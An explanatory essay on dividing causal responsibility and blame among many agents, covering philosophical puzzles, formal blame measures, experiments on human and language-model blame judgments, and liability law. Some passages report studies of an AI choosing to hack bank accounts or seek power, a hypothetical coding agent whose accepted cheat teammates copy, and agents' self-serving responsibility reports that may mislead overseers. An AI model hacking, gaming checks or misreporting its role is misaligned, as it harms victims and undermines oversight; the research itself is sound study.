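Any measure that tests agents one at a time can produce a responsibility gap, in which a group is responsible for an outcome but no member is. *Using Feasible Action-Space Reduction by Groups to fill Causal Responsibility Gaps* (2026) studies how this happens among moving agents. It covers only causal responsibility, not what the agents knew or intended.

The agents move on a grid. Each can stay where it is or move up to four squares in one of four directions, which makes 17 possible moves. To score a group's effect on another agent, the researchers count the moves open to that agent, then count again as if every member of the group had stood still. The score is the number of moves lost as a fraction of the second count. If a pedestrian had eight moves open but would have had ten with the group standing still, the group's score is 0.2.

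In one simulated scene, a robot crosses the path of seven pedestrians and collides with four of them. The robot and pedestrian 7 both block the same two moves of pedestrian 2, so each scores 0 when tested alone, but the pair scores above 0. When the researchers test agents one at a time, the robot restricts only three pedestrians, including two of the four it hits. For two of the seven pedestrians, they find nobody responsible. When they also test groups, they find that the robot restricts all seven.

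Holding everyone nearby responsible would close the gap but create a responsibility glut, in which too many agents are held responsible. The researchers' method instead identifies the smallest groups that have an effect. It starts with single agents that take away some of the affected agent's moves, then tests pairs of the remaining agents, then threes, and so on. Every agent found this way goes in the top tier. Agents that take away further moves only in combination with the top tier go in a second tier, and the process continues until nobody else has any effect.

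For pedestrian 7, testing agents one at a time identifies only pedestrian 8. The tiers also include the robot and pedestrian 2, which have an effect only as a pair. Pedestrian 6 appears in a lower tier because its move matters only when combined with what the other three do. In random simulations with eight agents, such group effects were most common when agents crossed a junction aggressively, and they diminished as the agents moved further apart.

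The tiers rank agents but don't measure how much more responsible one is than another. If someone has to distribute penalties, the researchers suggest using Shapley values afterwards. In the robot scene, the two methods gave nearly the same rankings. The main differences concerned pairs like the robot and pedestrian 2. The tiers always rank such a pair equally with agents that have an effect alone, whereas the Shapley value sometimes ranks the pair higher and sometimes lower.

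Shapley values also take more work to compute. They require a score for every possible group, which means 128 groups when seven others may have affected an agent and more than a million when there are 20. Assigning tiers can require fewer scores, because the search drops agents that gave way and stops testing an agent once it has a tier.

Chockler and Halpern's degree of responsibility leaves no gap in the case of pedestrian 2. The robot's move becomes decisive once pedestrian 7 stands still, so the robot and pedestrian 7 each get 1/2. The gap comes from the but-for test. A robot that checked its own conduct with that test would find that it had not restricted pedestrian 2 at all, and it would find the same if ten other agents were blocking the way with it.

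## Contributions too small to make a difference alone

The robot's move would have mattered if one pedestrian had stood still, but in other cases an agent's contribution to a harm seems too small to matter whatever anyone else does. A driver's exhaust adds a few particles to a city's air, and nobody would breathe any easier if that driver had stayed at home. Nefsky (2023), in *Participation, Collective Impact, and Your Instrumental Significance*, calls this the problem of collective impact. If enough people acted differently, they would prevent a serious harm, but no single choice seems to make a difference.

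Parfit (1984), in *Reasons and Persons*, gives the best-known example, the Harmless Torturers. In the bad old days, each of a thousand torturers inflicted severe pain on one victim by turning a switch many times. Now each torturer presses a button that turns the switch once on all thousand victims' machines. The victims suffer as much as before, but no torturer makes any victim's pain noticeably worse. Each of them can argue as follows:

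1. An act is wrong because of its effects on other people only if it leaves someone worse off than they would otherwise have been.
2. Nobody's pain gets worse unless they could notice the difference.
3. One press makes no difference that any victim could notice, however many others press.
4. So pressing the button is not wrong because of its effects.

The argument applies equally to all thousand torturers, even though their victims are in agony. It is especially awkward for consequentialists, who judge acts only by their outcomes and so can't reply that the torturers violate the victims' rights. Nearly everyone rejects the conclusion, but philosophers disagree about which premise is false.

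### One chicken in twenty-five

In *Do I Make a Difference?*, Kagan (2011) argues that a single contribution can make a difference. He starts with a shopper who buys a factory-farmed chicken from a butcher who orders another crate of 25 whenever he has sold 25. A shopper who doesn't know the count has a 1 in 25 chance of triggering an order for 25 more chickens, so the expected effect of the purchase is 1/25 × 25 = 1 chicken. If the butcher orders T chickens after every T sales, the expected effect is still 1/T × T = 1. The purchase will probably do no harm, but on average it does as much harm as if the butcher ordered one chicken for each one he sold.

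The shopper's place in the queue is irrelevant. If 67 people buy a chicken that day, the butcher orders two crates of 25, and he would have done the same if any one of them had stayed away, including the fiftieth. If exactly 75 people buy one, any one of them could have spared 25 chickens from suffering by staying away. The relevant chance is therefore the chance that the day's total is a multiple of 25, which depends on what the shopper knows.

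| What the shopper knows about the number of other buyers | Chance that the purchase triggers an order | Expected effect, in chickens |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1/25 | 1 |
| Exactly 66 | 0 | 0 |
| Between 60 and 69, all equally likely | 0 | 0 |
| Between 70 and 79, all equally likely | 1/10 | 2.5 |
| Exactly 74 | 1 | 25 |

Kagan accepts that a consequentialist can't object to the purchase if the shopper knows that there are exactly 66 other shoppers, but he thinks shoppers rarely have such knowledge.

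### When the threshold is far away

Budolfson (2018), in *The inefficacy objection to consequentialism*, argues that we often know enough to tell that the expected effect of one purchase differs from the average effect. In his example, Richard prints 20,000 paper T-shirts every month, sells between 14,000 and 16,000, and gives the rest to a neighbour who burns them. If he ever sells more than 18,000, he will print 25,000 the next month. A purchase could therefore lead to 5,000 extra shirts, but it would need a 1 in 5,000 chance of being that month's 18,001st sale for its expected effect to be one extra shirt.

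The real chance is far smaller. Suppose monthly sales follow a bell curve centred on 15,000 with a standard deviation of 500, so that about 95% of months fall in Richard's usual range. The chance of a total of exactly 18,001 is then about 1 in 80 billion, and the expected effect of a purchase is 0.00000006 of a shirt. Bell curves describe extreme events poorly, so suppose instead that in one month out of every thousand, any total up to 50,000 is equally likely. That raises the expected effect to about 0.0001 of a shirt, a ten-thousandth of the averaging argument's estimate.

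Budolfson says the reliability of such a buffer matters more than its size. Shops and wholesalers always have some meat that goes out of date and ends up as pet food, and this slack at each stage can absorb one shopper's decision before it affects a farm. Similarly, someone who switches off the lights changes a meter reading by an amount that is lost in rounding when the power company adds up its customers' electricity use.

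Kagan could answer that a butcher who wants neither empty shelves nor rotting stock has to keep orders close to sales. Barry and Øverland, in *Individual responsibility for carbon emissions*, think this may be right for shops, but point out that no such mechanism keeps pollution close to the amount needed to cause a given harm. The averaging argument therefore works for some harms but not others, and an agent can't tell which without knowing something about the system that connects its act to the harm.

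Buffers also create a strange incentive. Budolfson imagines factory farmers who deliberately raise more animals than they can sell, so that no single purchase affects production. This increases animal suffering, yet if only expected effects count, it also gives shoppers less reason to stop buying.

Some consequentialists accept verdicts of this kind. According to *When is Inefficacy Objectionable?* (2020), if everyone else is certain to cause the harm whatever I do, it is sensible to excuse me and fault the others. A moral theory has a problem only if people can all follow it successfully and still cause the harm together. That can happen, though, if each of them is sure that the others will cause the harm anyway, as with the three men at the car who each expect the other two to push.

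### Pain that nobody notices

The torturers are a harder case than the shopper because, if no press of a switch could ever change how a victim feels, the calculation would have no chance of a noticeable effect to include. Kagan replies that such a case is impossible. With all thousand switches off, a victim asked "Are you in pain?" would answer no. If no switch changed how the victim felt, that answer would stay the same as each switch was turned on, and the victim would still answer no with all thousand on, despite being in agony. At least one switch must therefore change how the victim feels.

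The difference may be tiny, with the victim perhaps reporting mild discomfort 11 times out of 100 instead of 10. It may also be undetectable in a direct comparison. Settings 66 and 67 might seem identical to the victim, although of the two, only 67 feels different from no current.

As Asker (2023) explains in *The problem of collective impact*, Nefsky rejects arguments of this kind and thinks that some harms increase gradually, without sharp thresholds. Whether these arguments succeed depends largely on how far we can trust the victim's reports. A person who isn't sure whether a twinge counts as pain might say yes one minute and no the next without feeling anything different. Kagan's argument shows that the victim's answers must change somewhere, but it is less clear that every change of answer reflects a change in pain.

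*Apparent Vagueness and Graded Harms* (2013) argues that it matters little whether many contributions each do a very small amount of harm or a few trigger a large amount, because the expected harm is much the same either way.

Parfit instead argues that pain can get worse without the sufferer noticing. In his example, a thousand people each have a pint of water, which they can pour into a cart for a thousand thirsty men to share equally. Once the cart holds a hundred pints, each man will get a tenth of a pint, and one more pint will add only a thousandth of a pint to his share, too little for him to notice. If an unnoticeable addition can't relieve thirst, then 101 pints relieve it no better than 100, 102 no better than 101, and so on. It would follow that a full pint per man relieves thirst no better than a tenth of a pint, which is absurd. Parfit concludes that someone can mind a pain slightly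 less without being able to tell.

If we accept this and assume that the effects add up evenly, each torturer causes a thousandth of a severe pain in each of a thousand victims. His total is 1,000 × 1/1,000 = 1 severe pain, the same amount he used to inflict on one person.

Asker also reports Nefsky's worry that a giver's wish to keep the water might outweigh a chance of very slightly relieving someone's thirst. That seems too pessimistic in the water cart case, because every man receives a slight benefit and together these benefits add up to one man's relief. The worry is much stronger where a known buffer separates the act from its effect.

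### What the group does together

The remaining replies reject the premise that an act can be wrong because of its effects only if it leaves someone worse off. In 1984 Parfit held that an act can also be wrong because the agent belongs to a group that together harms people. He then had to define who belongs to the group. Suppose X and Y each do something sufficient to kill a man. He would have lived if both had acted differently, but he would also have lived if X, Y and Fred Astaire all had. To exclude Astaire, Parfit counted only the smallest group whose members could have prevented the harm by all acting differently.

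This rule doesn't always pick out one group. Suppose five people stand on a platform to save a hundred trapped miners, when four would be enough. The rescue would have failed if any two had stayed away, so ten pairs qualify as the smallest group. Parfit proposed a separate rule for the water cart, under which people ought to contribute if they know that everyone's contributing would do the most good and believe that enough others will. Someone with no idea what the others will do doesn't meet the second condition.

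In *What We Together Do*, an unfinished draft, Parfit (1988) withdraws the appeal to groups. He argues partly from a case in which a torturer's nephew visits on a holiday and wants to press the button. The machines are already half on, but his uncle tells him not to worry, because lightning turned them on and nobody else is working that day. The nephew acts alone if this is true, but joins a group if the uncle is lying and other torturers turned the machines on. His press has the same effect on the victims either way, and Parfit thinks the objection to it is the same too.

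The story is persuasive because a view that relied only on group membership would excuse the nephew if lightning had turned on the machines. Parfit adds that we can't say who belongs to a harmful group without asking whose acts had real effects, so we have to consider single acts again.

Nefsky criticises Wieland and van Oeveren's later version of the group view, on which anyone who adds to the quantity that does the good or harm counts as taking part. In one example, two starving hikers find a vending machine that sells granola bars for $4 and gives no change. One passer-by puts in $5 and another puts in $10, enough for three bars. A third could add a quarter, but $15.25 also buys only three bars. The third passer-by would take part by adding the quarter, but it is hard to see any moral reason to do it. And if taking part were all that mattered, each person at the water cart could add a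 single drop and keep the rest of the pint, leaving the men thirsty.

### Helping without making the difference

Nefsky's own answer is that an act can help bring about an outcome without deciding whether it occurs. As Asker describes the account, an act can help if, when the agent acts, it is possible that the outcome will fail to occur partly because too few people act that way, and also possible that it will occur partly because enough people do.

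Asker illustrates this with passengers bailing out a sinking ship with buckets. Each bucketful can help as long as the ship could still either sink or be saved, even if no single bucketful decides which. If the ship has infallible pumps that will start just before it is too late, bailing is superfluous because the ship was never going to sink. This is so even if the passengers empty the ship themselves and their bailing is part of what saves it. By the same reasoning, a torturer who refuses to press can help to spare the victims if it is still possible that enough others will refuse.

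This account suits an agent that can't see the others, since it can rarely rule out either possibility. However, its conditions apply equally whether a good outcome has a one-in-a-million chance or an even one, so they don't settle how much an agent should give up to help. Asker argues that the account fails tests implied by Nefsky's own criticisms of other views. One test is that the reason it gives for helping must be strong enough to outweigh minor inconvenience.

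### Being among those who did it

Barry and Øverland ask what is wrong with contributing to a harm that will certainly happen anyway. In their example, Robinson lives on a small island in a lake. Tom and 50 other people shovel garden waste into the lake, the water rises, and Robinson drowns. Tom knows that 40 loads would have been enough.

On this view, Tom still has a reason not to shovel. Its strength depends on how bad the outcome is and on the probability that his load will be among those that flood the island. If people add their loads one after another, the first 40 loads drown Robinson and the last 11 have no effect on him. If Tom doesn't know his place in the order, the probability is 40/51, or about 0.78.

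They consider this reason weaker than the reason against an act that Robinson's death depends on. If Robinson will die whether or not Tom shovels, Tom may shovel when that is the only way to save someone else's life, but not just to help a neighbour tidy her garden. If Robinson would survive without Tom's shovelling, Tom may not shovel even to save the other person.

They don't base the reason on the NESS test, because they think the test would count a rock that flies through an already broken window as a cause of the breakage. Wright's version excludes that rock, just as it excludes the late fire.

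Barry and Øverland's own proposal gives Tom an incentive to recruit more shovellers. If he persuades another 349 people to shovel, the probability that his load is among the 40 falls to 0.1 and his reason to stop becomes much weaker, although Robinson is no safer. The Shapley value creates a similar incentive. Barry and Øverland also say that if all 51 people shovel at the same instant from the same distance, every one of them contributes, so the probability should presumably be 1. It is hard to see why Tom should have a stronger reason to stop because his neighbours happen to shovel at the same moment.

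### Deciding without seeing the others

Suppose Tom can't see the other 50 people and has to guess how likely each is to shovel. In the table, they decide independently, and the loads go in one at a time, in random order.

| Chance that each other person shovels | Chance that Tom's load decides whether Robinson drowns | Chance that Tom's load is among the 40 that drown him |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.00003 | 0.00004 |
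| 78% | 0.14 | 0.55 |
| 95% | 0.00002 | 0.83 |
| 100% | 0 | 0.78 |

Someone who follows Kagan should use the middle column. At 95%, Tom has about a 1 in 40,000 chance of making the difference between life and death for Robinson. That risk is small, but probably still too large to take for a tidy garden. It might be acceptable if Tom had a great deal to lose by keeping his waste.

The figure also depends heavily on the assumption that the others decide independently. If Tom has no idea how many will shovel and treats every number from 0 to 50 as equally likely, his chance of deciding the outcome is 1 in 51, or about 2%. An agent that can't see the others should therefore be careful about assuming it is far from a threshold.

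Barry and Øverland would use the last column, which gives Tom a strong reason to stop at 95% and at 100%. On Nefsky's account, Tom can help save Robinson by holding back, unless the outcome is already settled, as it is at 100%. Parfit's smallest-group rule gives no clear answer if all 51 shovel, because any 12 of them could have saved Robinson by holding back.

On Parfit's later view, Tom should hold back if he loses nothing by it and there is any chance that enough others will hold back too, because doing so can't make things worse and might make them better. If he would lose something, he has to estimate how likely the others are to join him.

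## Blame and what each agent knew

How far Tom is to blame for Robinson's drowning depends partly on what he believed about his neighbours when he picked up his shovel. Chockler and Halpern measure this with a *degree of blame*, which is the degree of responsibility that an agent should have expected to have, given its beliefs. To calculate it, we list the situations that the agent thought possible before acting, and work out the act's degree of responsibility for the harm in each one. We then multiply each degree by the probability that the agent gave to that situation, and add up the results.

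Chockler and Halpern give the example of a firing squad of ten marksmen. One rifle holds live bullets and the other nine hold blanks, but none of the marksmen knows who has the live bullets. All ten fire and the prisoner dies. The marksman with the live bullets has a degree of responsibility of 1, and the others have 0. But each of them thought there was a 1 in 10 chance that his rifle was the live one, so each has a degree of blame of 1/10 × 1 + 9/10 × 0 = 1/10.

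An agent's degrees of responsibility and blame can be at opposite extremes. A marksman who fires the live rifle while certain that it holds blanks has a degree of responsibility of 1 and a degree of blame of 0. The values are reversed if he fires blanks while certain that he is killing the prisoner.

### What it would have cost to act differently

Blame also depends on what the agent would have had to give up. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018), in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*, describe Bob, who could save another man only by sacrificing his own life. Bob does nothing and the man dies. Bob's choice made all the difference, but we don't usually blame people for refusing to die. They therefore compare what the agent did with each thing it could have done instead:

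blameworthiness = δ × (N − extra cost) / N

Here δ is how much more likely the agent's act made the harm than the alternative would have, according to the agent's beliefs. The extra cost is how much more the alternative would have cost the agent, or 0 if it would have cost no more. N is a number larger than the cost of any available act. The agent's blameworthiness is the highest result across all the alternatives.

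Suppose dying has a cost of 100 and N is 101. Bob's blameworthiness is then 1 × 1/101, or about 0.01. If he could have saved the man by ruining a pair of shoes, at a cost of 1, it would be 100/101, or about 0.99. If N is 1,000 instead, his blameworthiness for refusing to die rises to 0.9. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner say that the right N depends on the situation and is somewhat subjective. Anyone using the formula therefore has to judge how much sacrifice to expect of people in order to choose N.

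Their measure also replaces the degree of responsibility with δ, the difference the agent expected to make. This changes the result for Able, who leans on the car with Baker and Charlie. His degree of responsibility is 1 if exactly one of the others pushes and 1/2 if both do. If he thinks that each will push with probability p, independently of the other, his degree of blame is 2p(1 − p) + p²/2. His blameworthiness is only 2p(1 − p) if he would lose nothing by holding back.

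| Chance, in Able's view, that each of the others pushes | Degree of blame | Blameworthiness |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.625 | 0.5 |
| 90% | 0.585 | 0.18 |
| 100% | 0.5 | 0 |

If Able is sure that the other two will push, he escapes all blameworthiness but still has a degree of blame of 1/2.

### A lake that everyone overfishes

*Blameworthiness in Multi-Agent Settings* (Friedenberg and Halpern, 2019) shows that when blame depends on what each agent believed, a large group can cause a harm for which each member bears almost no blame. In its example, a hundred fishermen share a lake, and all the fish will die if ten or more of them overfish. Each fisherman expects at least ten others to overfish, so he sees no point in holding back, and all the fish die. Each fisherman's blameworthiness is close to 0, and it is hard to call his beliefs unreasonable, since they came true.

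Chockler and Halpern's measure does only slightly better. A fisherman who was certain that all 99 others would overfish has a degree of blame of 1/91, because 90 of them would have had to stop before his own choice mattered.

Friedenberg and Halpern start with the group instead. They compare the chance of the harm as things stood with its chance after some joint effort the group could have made, such as installing sensors to monitor catches or lobbying for a legal limit. They then discount the difference according to how burdensome that effort would have been, including the work of organising it. If no two fishermen speak the same language, organising is so hard that even the group's blameworthiness is close to 0. If a system of fines would have saved the fish with little effort, the group's blameworthiness is high. They then use the Shapley value to divide the group's blameworthiness among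 its members, so a hundred identical fishermen each get a hundredth of it.

In one worked example, a committee of seven needs four votes to pass a bill. All the members think the bill should pass, but five vote against it for outside reasons, such as their constituents' opinions, and it fails. Member 1, who voted no, believed that each of the other six had a 60% chance of voting yes. She also believed that any n members could put pressure on the committee at a total cost of 100n, which would raise each person's chance of voting yes by 5n percentage points. Changing her own vote would have cost another 2,000.

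If all seven had applied pressure, the others' chances of voting yes would have risen to 95%. The bill's chance of passing would then have risen from 0.544 to 0.998, a gain of 0.453 for a cost of 700, even with member 1 voting no. The published results imply that N is 5,000, so the group's blameworthiness is 0.453 × 4,300/5,000 = 0.390. Member 1's share is 0.073. Each of the other rows in the table changes one thing about her case.

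| What is different | Group's blameworthiness | Member's share |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.390 | 0.073 |
| Changing her own vote costs 500 | 0.390 | 0.120 |
| Pressure adds 3n points, not 5n | 0.317 | 0.079 |
| Pressure costs 150n, not 100n | 0.361 | 0.068 |
| The others start at 40%, not 60% | 0.560 | 0.125 |
| She voted yes | 0.157 | 0.022 |

Less effective pressure lowers the group's figure but raises the member's share, because her own vote matters more when the group can do less. In the last row, she voted the right way but still bears a little of the blame, since she could have pressured her colleagues.

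The figure for the group's blame is more persuasive than its division among the members. Friedenberg and Halpern mention an objection from the philosopher Cooper, who compared some group wrongs to a stew in which no ingredient accounts for a definite share of the flavour. Kaiserman's objection to a fixed total of responsibility also applies here, since a fisherman who kept quiet when he could easily have proposed a limit seems no less to blame if more people kept quiet with him.

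### Expecting the worst of others

Expecting others to act badly serves as an excuse under the individual measure, but it can increase a committee member's blame. A member who thinks her colleagues have only a 40% chance of voting yes bears a larger share of the blame than one who thinks they have a 60% chance, because joint pressure could raise the chance of a yes vote by more. Friedenberg and Halpern note that her blame would fall again if the others were so unlikely to vote yes that pressure was hopeless. An agent that expects others to do harm therefore has a reason to try to stop them, as long as it can do so without too much sacrifice.

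An agent may also have to foresee how others will respond to its act. If one of Vaid's coding agents knew that its teammates would copy an accepted cheat, and cheated anyway, it would be partly to blame for the copying. If it thought copying was impossible, its degree of blame for the copying would be 0, unless we decide it should have known better.

### Choosing not to find out

It is hard to decide which beliefs to judge an agent by. Chockler and Halpern's doctor has degree of blame 0 if it never occurred to him that his drug could kill a patient with high blood pressure. A lawyer could reply that the medical literature describes the danger, so he should have taken the patient's blood pressure. Given what he would then have known, his degree of blame is high. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner add a doctor too lazy to read the warnings sent to him, and a driver who has had several beers and thinks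 he is safe to drive. They would judge both agents by the beliefs the agents ought to have had. But the formulas work with any set of beliefs and don't determine which set is right.

If we used only actual beliefs, agents could lower their expected blame by staying ignorant, but only if ignorance let them believe something that the evidence doesn't support, as the doctor did when he assumed that the drug was safe. Suppose a marksman in the firing squad can check his rifle before he fires. There is a 1 in 10 chance that he finds live bullets, in which case firing gives him a degree of blame of 1, and a 9 in 10 chance that he finds blanks, in which case his degree of blame is 0. His expected degree of blame if he checks is therefore 1/10, the same as his degree of blame if he fires without checking.

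But a marksman who doesn't look also gives up the chance to act differently. If he would have refused to fire on finding live bullets, checking would have reduced the prisoner's chance of death by 1/10. We can treat the failure to check as a separate act, with a blameworthiness of 1/10 before any discount for the burden of checking. This seems fairer than pretending the agent knew what the check would have revealed. It also means that two doctors who skip the same test are equally careless, even if only one has a patient with high blood pressure.

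Chockler and Halpern consider a third set of beliefs, those someone would hold after the harm. Suppose Joe sprays insecticide, which raises his neighbour Glenn's chance of catching a cold from 20% to 30%. Before Glenn falls ill, there is a 1/10 chance that the spray will give him a cold he would otherwise have avoided. Once he has a cold, the chance that the spray was responsible is 10/30, so Joe's degree of blame rises from 1/10 to 1/3. Joe could have known only the first figure when he sprayed.

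### What people take into account

*Causal Responsibility and Counterfactuals* (Lagnado, Gerstenberg and Zultan, 2013) tested whether people's judgments follow Chockler and Halpern's degree of responsibility. Forty people rated, from 0 to 100, how responsible a player called A was for a team's result. Each player had to click on a moving dot often enough in a limited time. Some teams needed every player to succeed, some needed only one, and others combined these two rules.

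The ratings depended partly on how close A came to deciding the result. Among teams that couldn't win without A, the mean rating was 48 when two teammates' results would have had to change before A's mattered, and 58 when one would have had to. It was 82 and 90 in two cases where A alone could have changed the outcome.

But people also considered how important A had seemed before anyone played, which the researchers call criticality. The researchers compared two cases in which one other player's result would have had to change for A's result to decide the outcome. A's mean rating was 66 if the team couldn't win without A, but only 25 if A was one of three players any of whom would have been enough. When all four members of a team failed, people held A more responsible if the team had needed all four to succeed than if it had needed just one. Chockler and Halpern's measure reverses that order,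 giving A 1/4 when the team needed all four and 1 when it needed just one.

The degree of responsibility alone correlated with the ratings at 0.77, and a weighted combination of it and criticality correlated at 0.90. Some of that improvement may come from fitting the weight to the same ratings, but the fitting can't have produced the reversal, which matches a familiar reaction to bystanders. When any one of twenty onlookers could have stopped an attack, we tend to hold each of them less responsible than someone who watched alone.

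Every player in this game had the same aim. When aims differ, people take them into account too. Wu and co-authors ran three experiments on helping and hindering, and the model that best fitted people's judgments of responsibility combined what an agent caused with what it seemed to intend.

### When one of the agents is an AI

In *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, Carro and Lagnado (2026) gave British and American participants short stories in which a user and an AI system cause financial losses by hacking bank accounts. Participants rated the user's and the AI system's blame from 0 to 100.

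In the second of the five studies, with about 160 participants, the stories varied how much the AI decided for itself. When the user ordered the AI to hack the accounts, mean blame was 87 for the user and 47 for the AI. When the user asked only for money and the AI chose to hack, the user's blame fell to 50 and the AI's rose to 74. Also giving the AI its own goal of pursuing power made no further difference, with means of 49 for the user and 73 for the AI.

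In the third study, another 160 people read versions in which the AI gave the instructions and a human did the hacking.

| Role | Blame if human | Blame if AI |
|---|---|---|
| Orders the hacking | 87 | 57 |
| Carries out that order | 87 | 47 |
| Asks only for money | 50 | 25 |
| Chooses to hack in order to get it | 94 | 74 |

In every role, people blamed a human 20 to 40 points more than an AI. Carro and Lagnado suggest this is because people see an AI as less autonomous, since a human can refuse an order. That explanation best fits the second row, where the gap is widest. It fits the power-seeking AI less well, because the AI's extra autonomy didn't increase the blame it received.

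A fourth study added the AI's developer. In one version, the developer found in testing that the system could attack banks and released it anyway. In the other, the developer never ran the tests. Participants judged the two developers about equally, which suggests that people don't accept ignorance as an excuse when the agent could have found out. The comparison is imperfect, though, because the user ordered the hacking in the first version and asked only for money in the second.

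In *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams*, Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues (2026) had participants read about a two-member team at a bank that made a harmful mistake in processing loans, such as discriminating against applicants. The human employee's partner was either another human or an AI, and nothing in the story showed which of the two was at fault. In four studies with 302, 602, 296 and 601 participants, people held the employee 7 to 14 points more responsible on a 100-point scale when the partner was an AI.

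This happened even when participants imagined being the employee. In the first study, they gave themselves 48 points with an AI partner and 41 with a human one. The AI's perceived autonomy helped explain the effect, but how much of a mind people thought it had did not. The researchers didn't preregister the studies, but the effect appeared in all four.

Carro and Lagnado's participants often blamed the AI more than its user, but only when the story stated that the AI had chosen the harmful act. When nobody knows who made the mistake, people apparently assume that only the human had a choice, which may explain why the two groups of researchers got different results.

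### How language models divide blame

Language models now make such judgments too, sometimes about harms they helped to cause. *Do LLM Agents Compromise Like Humans?* (Okada, Garg and colleagues, 2026) describes a foraging game played by 800 paired agents running Llama-3.3-70B, a 2024 model, and compares them with 764 people who had played it earlier. Each partner chose one of nine places to look for food, and the pair went to the midpoint of their choices. Places further out offered more food but a higher risk of attack by a predator. After each of 60 rounds, each partner divided the credit or blame between the two of them on a scale from 0 to 1.

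People claimed more credit for successes than blame for failures, by an average of 0.081, and the agents did the same by 0.031. People and agents differed more in how they used the evidence of who had taken the risk. For each step a person had gone beyond their partner, they accepted 0.066 more of the responsibility after an attack and 0.042 more after a success. The agents accepted 0.036 more after an attack and 0.049 more after a success. After an attack, a person who had gone three steps further than their partner would therefore accept about 0.20 more of the blame, while an agent would accept about 0.11 more.

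People whose choices gave more weight to their partner's interests also showed less of the self-serving bias. This link was weaker among the agents and disappeared once the researchers controlled for the distance between the partners. Okada and colleagues warn against relying on agents' own reports of responsibility to oversee them, because those reports may reveal little about how the agents decide. The warning is reasonable, but the evidence comes from one model, whose appetite for risk the researchers set by giving it a persona.

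Models also differ from people when they judge others. In *Language models assign responsibility based on actual rather than counterfactual contributions*, Xiang, Bigelow and colleagues (2025) asked three models to assign responsibility to partners in a joint task. The models' judgments depended mostly on how much force each partner had applied, while people's depended on how hard each had tried and could have tried. By the models' standard, a weak partner who tries hard and fails looks worse than a strong one who barely tries. In *Actual or counterfactual?*, Bigelow, Xiang and colleagues (2025) tested ten models and found that the difference appeared when models judged failures rather than successes, so it matters most for blame.

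In *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning*, Yu, Kong and colleagues (2026) compared 32 models' answers to 7,639 questions with human answers. In one story, a general lets a platoon leader choose which of two buildings to strike. One is empty and the other has workers inside, but the general doesn't know about the workers. The platoon leader does, and orders a strike on their building anyway. A soldier who also knows carries it out. The models rated each person's responsibility and blame as high, medium, low or none. The best model, Grok-4.3, gave the same answer as the humans 58% of the time. Its rankings of the people within each story had an average correlation of 0.63 with the human rankings.

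### Whether the judgments are right

The human answers in that comparison came from two psychology experts, and Yu and colleagues kept only the questions on which both agreed. A high score would therefore show that a model agrees with two people about cases they found clear, but not that their answers were correct.

Ordinary people's judgments still matter in practice because, as Carro and Lagnado point out, legal decisions about causation often rest on common sense. Their results may therefore help to predict what courts will find persuasive. Such judgments can also show that a formula doesn't match what people mean by "responsible", as the team game did. But people's ratings can change when the conduct doesn't. In Carro and Lagnado's last study, the user again asked only for money, but the story described the AI as two components, a language model that planned the hacking and a tool that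 carried it out. The user's mean blame fell from 50 to 28, and it is hard to see how both figures could be right for the same request.

The same kind of check exposes errors in language models. In *Language Models Show a "Women-Are-Wonderful" Effect in Blame Attribution* (2026), researchers changed the gender of the people in accounts of personal conflicts. When they made the other party a woman, the odds that a model would find the person telling the story at fault rose 2.7-fold for Qwen-32B, 3.5-fold for DeepSeek, 8.1-fold for Llama-70B and 9.2-fold for GPT-5 mini. Making the storyteller a woman lowered those odds in all four models.

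If a verdict changes when only an irrelevant detail has changed, at least one of the two verdicts is wrong, although this check doesn't show which. The check is harder to apply when an AI and a human swap roles, because people disagree about whether it matters which of them is the AI. If the AI couldn't have refused the order, blaming it less is justified. If it could have, the 40-point gap in blame between a human and an AI who carry out the same order looks more like prejudice.

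## How courts divide liability among several parties

After a jury decides how much each party was at fault, a court still has to work out what each must pay. Suppose a jury finds Able, Baker and Charlie each 30% at fault for the loss of Paul's $9,000 car, and Paul 10% at fault for leaving the handbrake off. Able and Baker can pay, but Charlie has no money, so someone else must bear Charlie's $2,700 share of the loss.

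Under joint and several liability, Paul can collect everything he is owed from Able, Baker or Charlie alone. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (Nguyen, Xu et al., 2026) points out that this applies even to a defendant who is only 1% at fault. A defendant who pays more than his share can try to recover the excess from the others, so Able and Baker bear the risk that Charlie cannot pay. Under several liability, each man owes only his own share, so Paul bears that risk. Proportionate liability is usually another name for several liability. Some American states instead divide a share that cannot be collected among everyone else in proportion to their fault, including the victim if he was partly to blame.

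| Rule, if Charlie can't pay | Able pays | Baker pays | Paul bears |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint and several | $4,050 | $4,050 | $900 |
| Several (proportionate) | $2,700 | $2,700 | $3,600 |
| Reallocation | $3,857 | $3,857 | $1,286 |

The first row assumes that whichever man Paul sues recovers half of what he paid from the other.

Many states combine these rules, for example by making a defendant jointly and severally liable only if his share of the fault reaches a threshold, commonly 50% or 51%. Most states would deduct Paul's 10% share of the fault from his compensation, but under the older rule of contributory negligence he would get nothing. A common compromise gives nothing to victims who were half or more at fault. A small change in a jury's percentages can therefore decide who pays for most of a loss.

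Joint and several liability fits Kaiserman's view that one wrongdoer's responsibility doesn't shrink because others took part, though it can seem harsh on a defendant who was barely at fault. Each man is liable for the car's full value, but Paul can collect it only once.

Courts need rules for dividing liability only when they can't separate the losses by cause. If one person dents a door and another breaks a window, each owes for his own damage. *Causation and the Incentives of Multiple Injurers* (Lando and Schweizer, 2021) cites a 1952 Texas case in which two companies released different amounts of pollutants into a lake and killed the plaintiff's fish. The court considered the damage indivisible and held the companies jointly liable. Other courts have divided such losses by rough measures, such as the amount or toxicity of each company's waste.

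### Tesla's third of a crash

On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in Key Largo, Florida, with its Autopilot driver-assistance system engaged. He dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. The car ran a stop sign at about 62 miles per hour and hit a parked SUV, killing Naibel Benavides Leon, who was standing next to it, and severely injuring her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

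In August 2025 a federal jury in Miami found McGee 67% responsible and Tesla 33%. McGee wasn't a defendant because he had already settled with the plaintiffs, according to Marquette Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla*. His share of the responsibility still reduced what Tesla had to pay.

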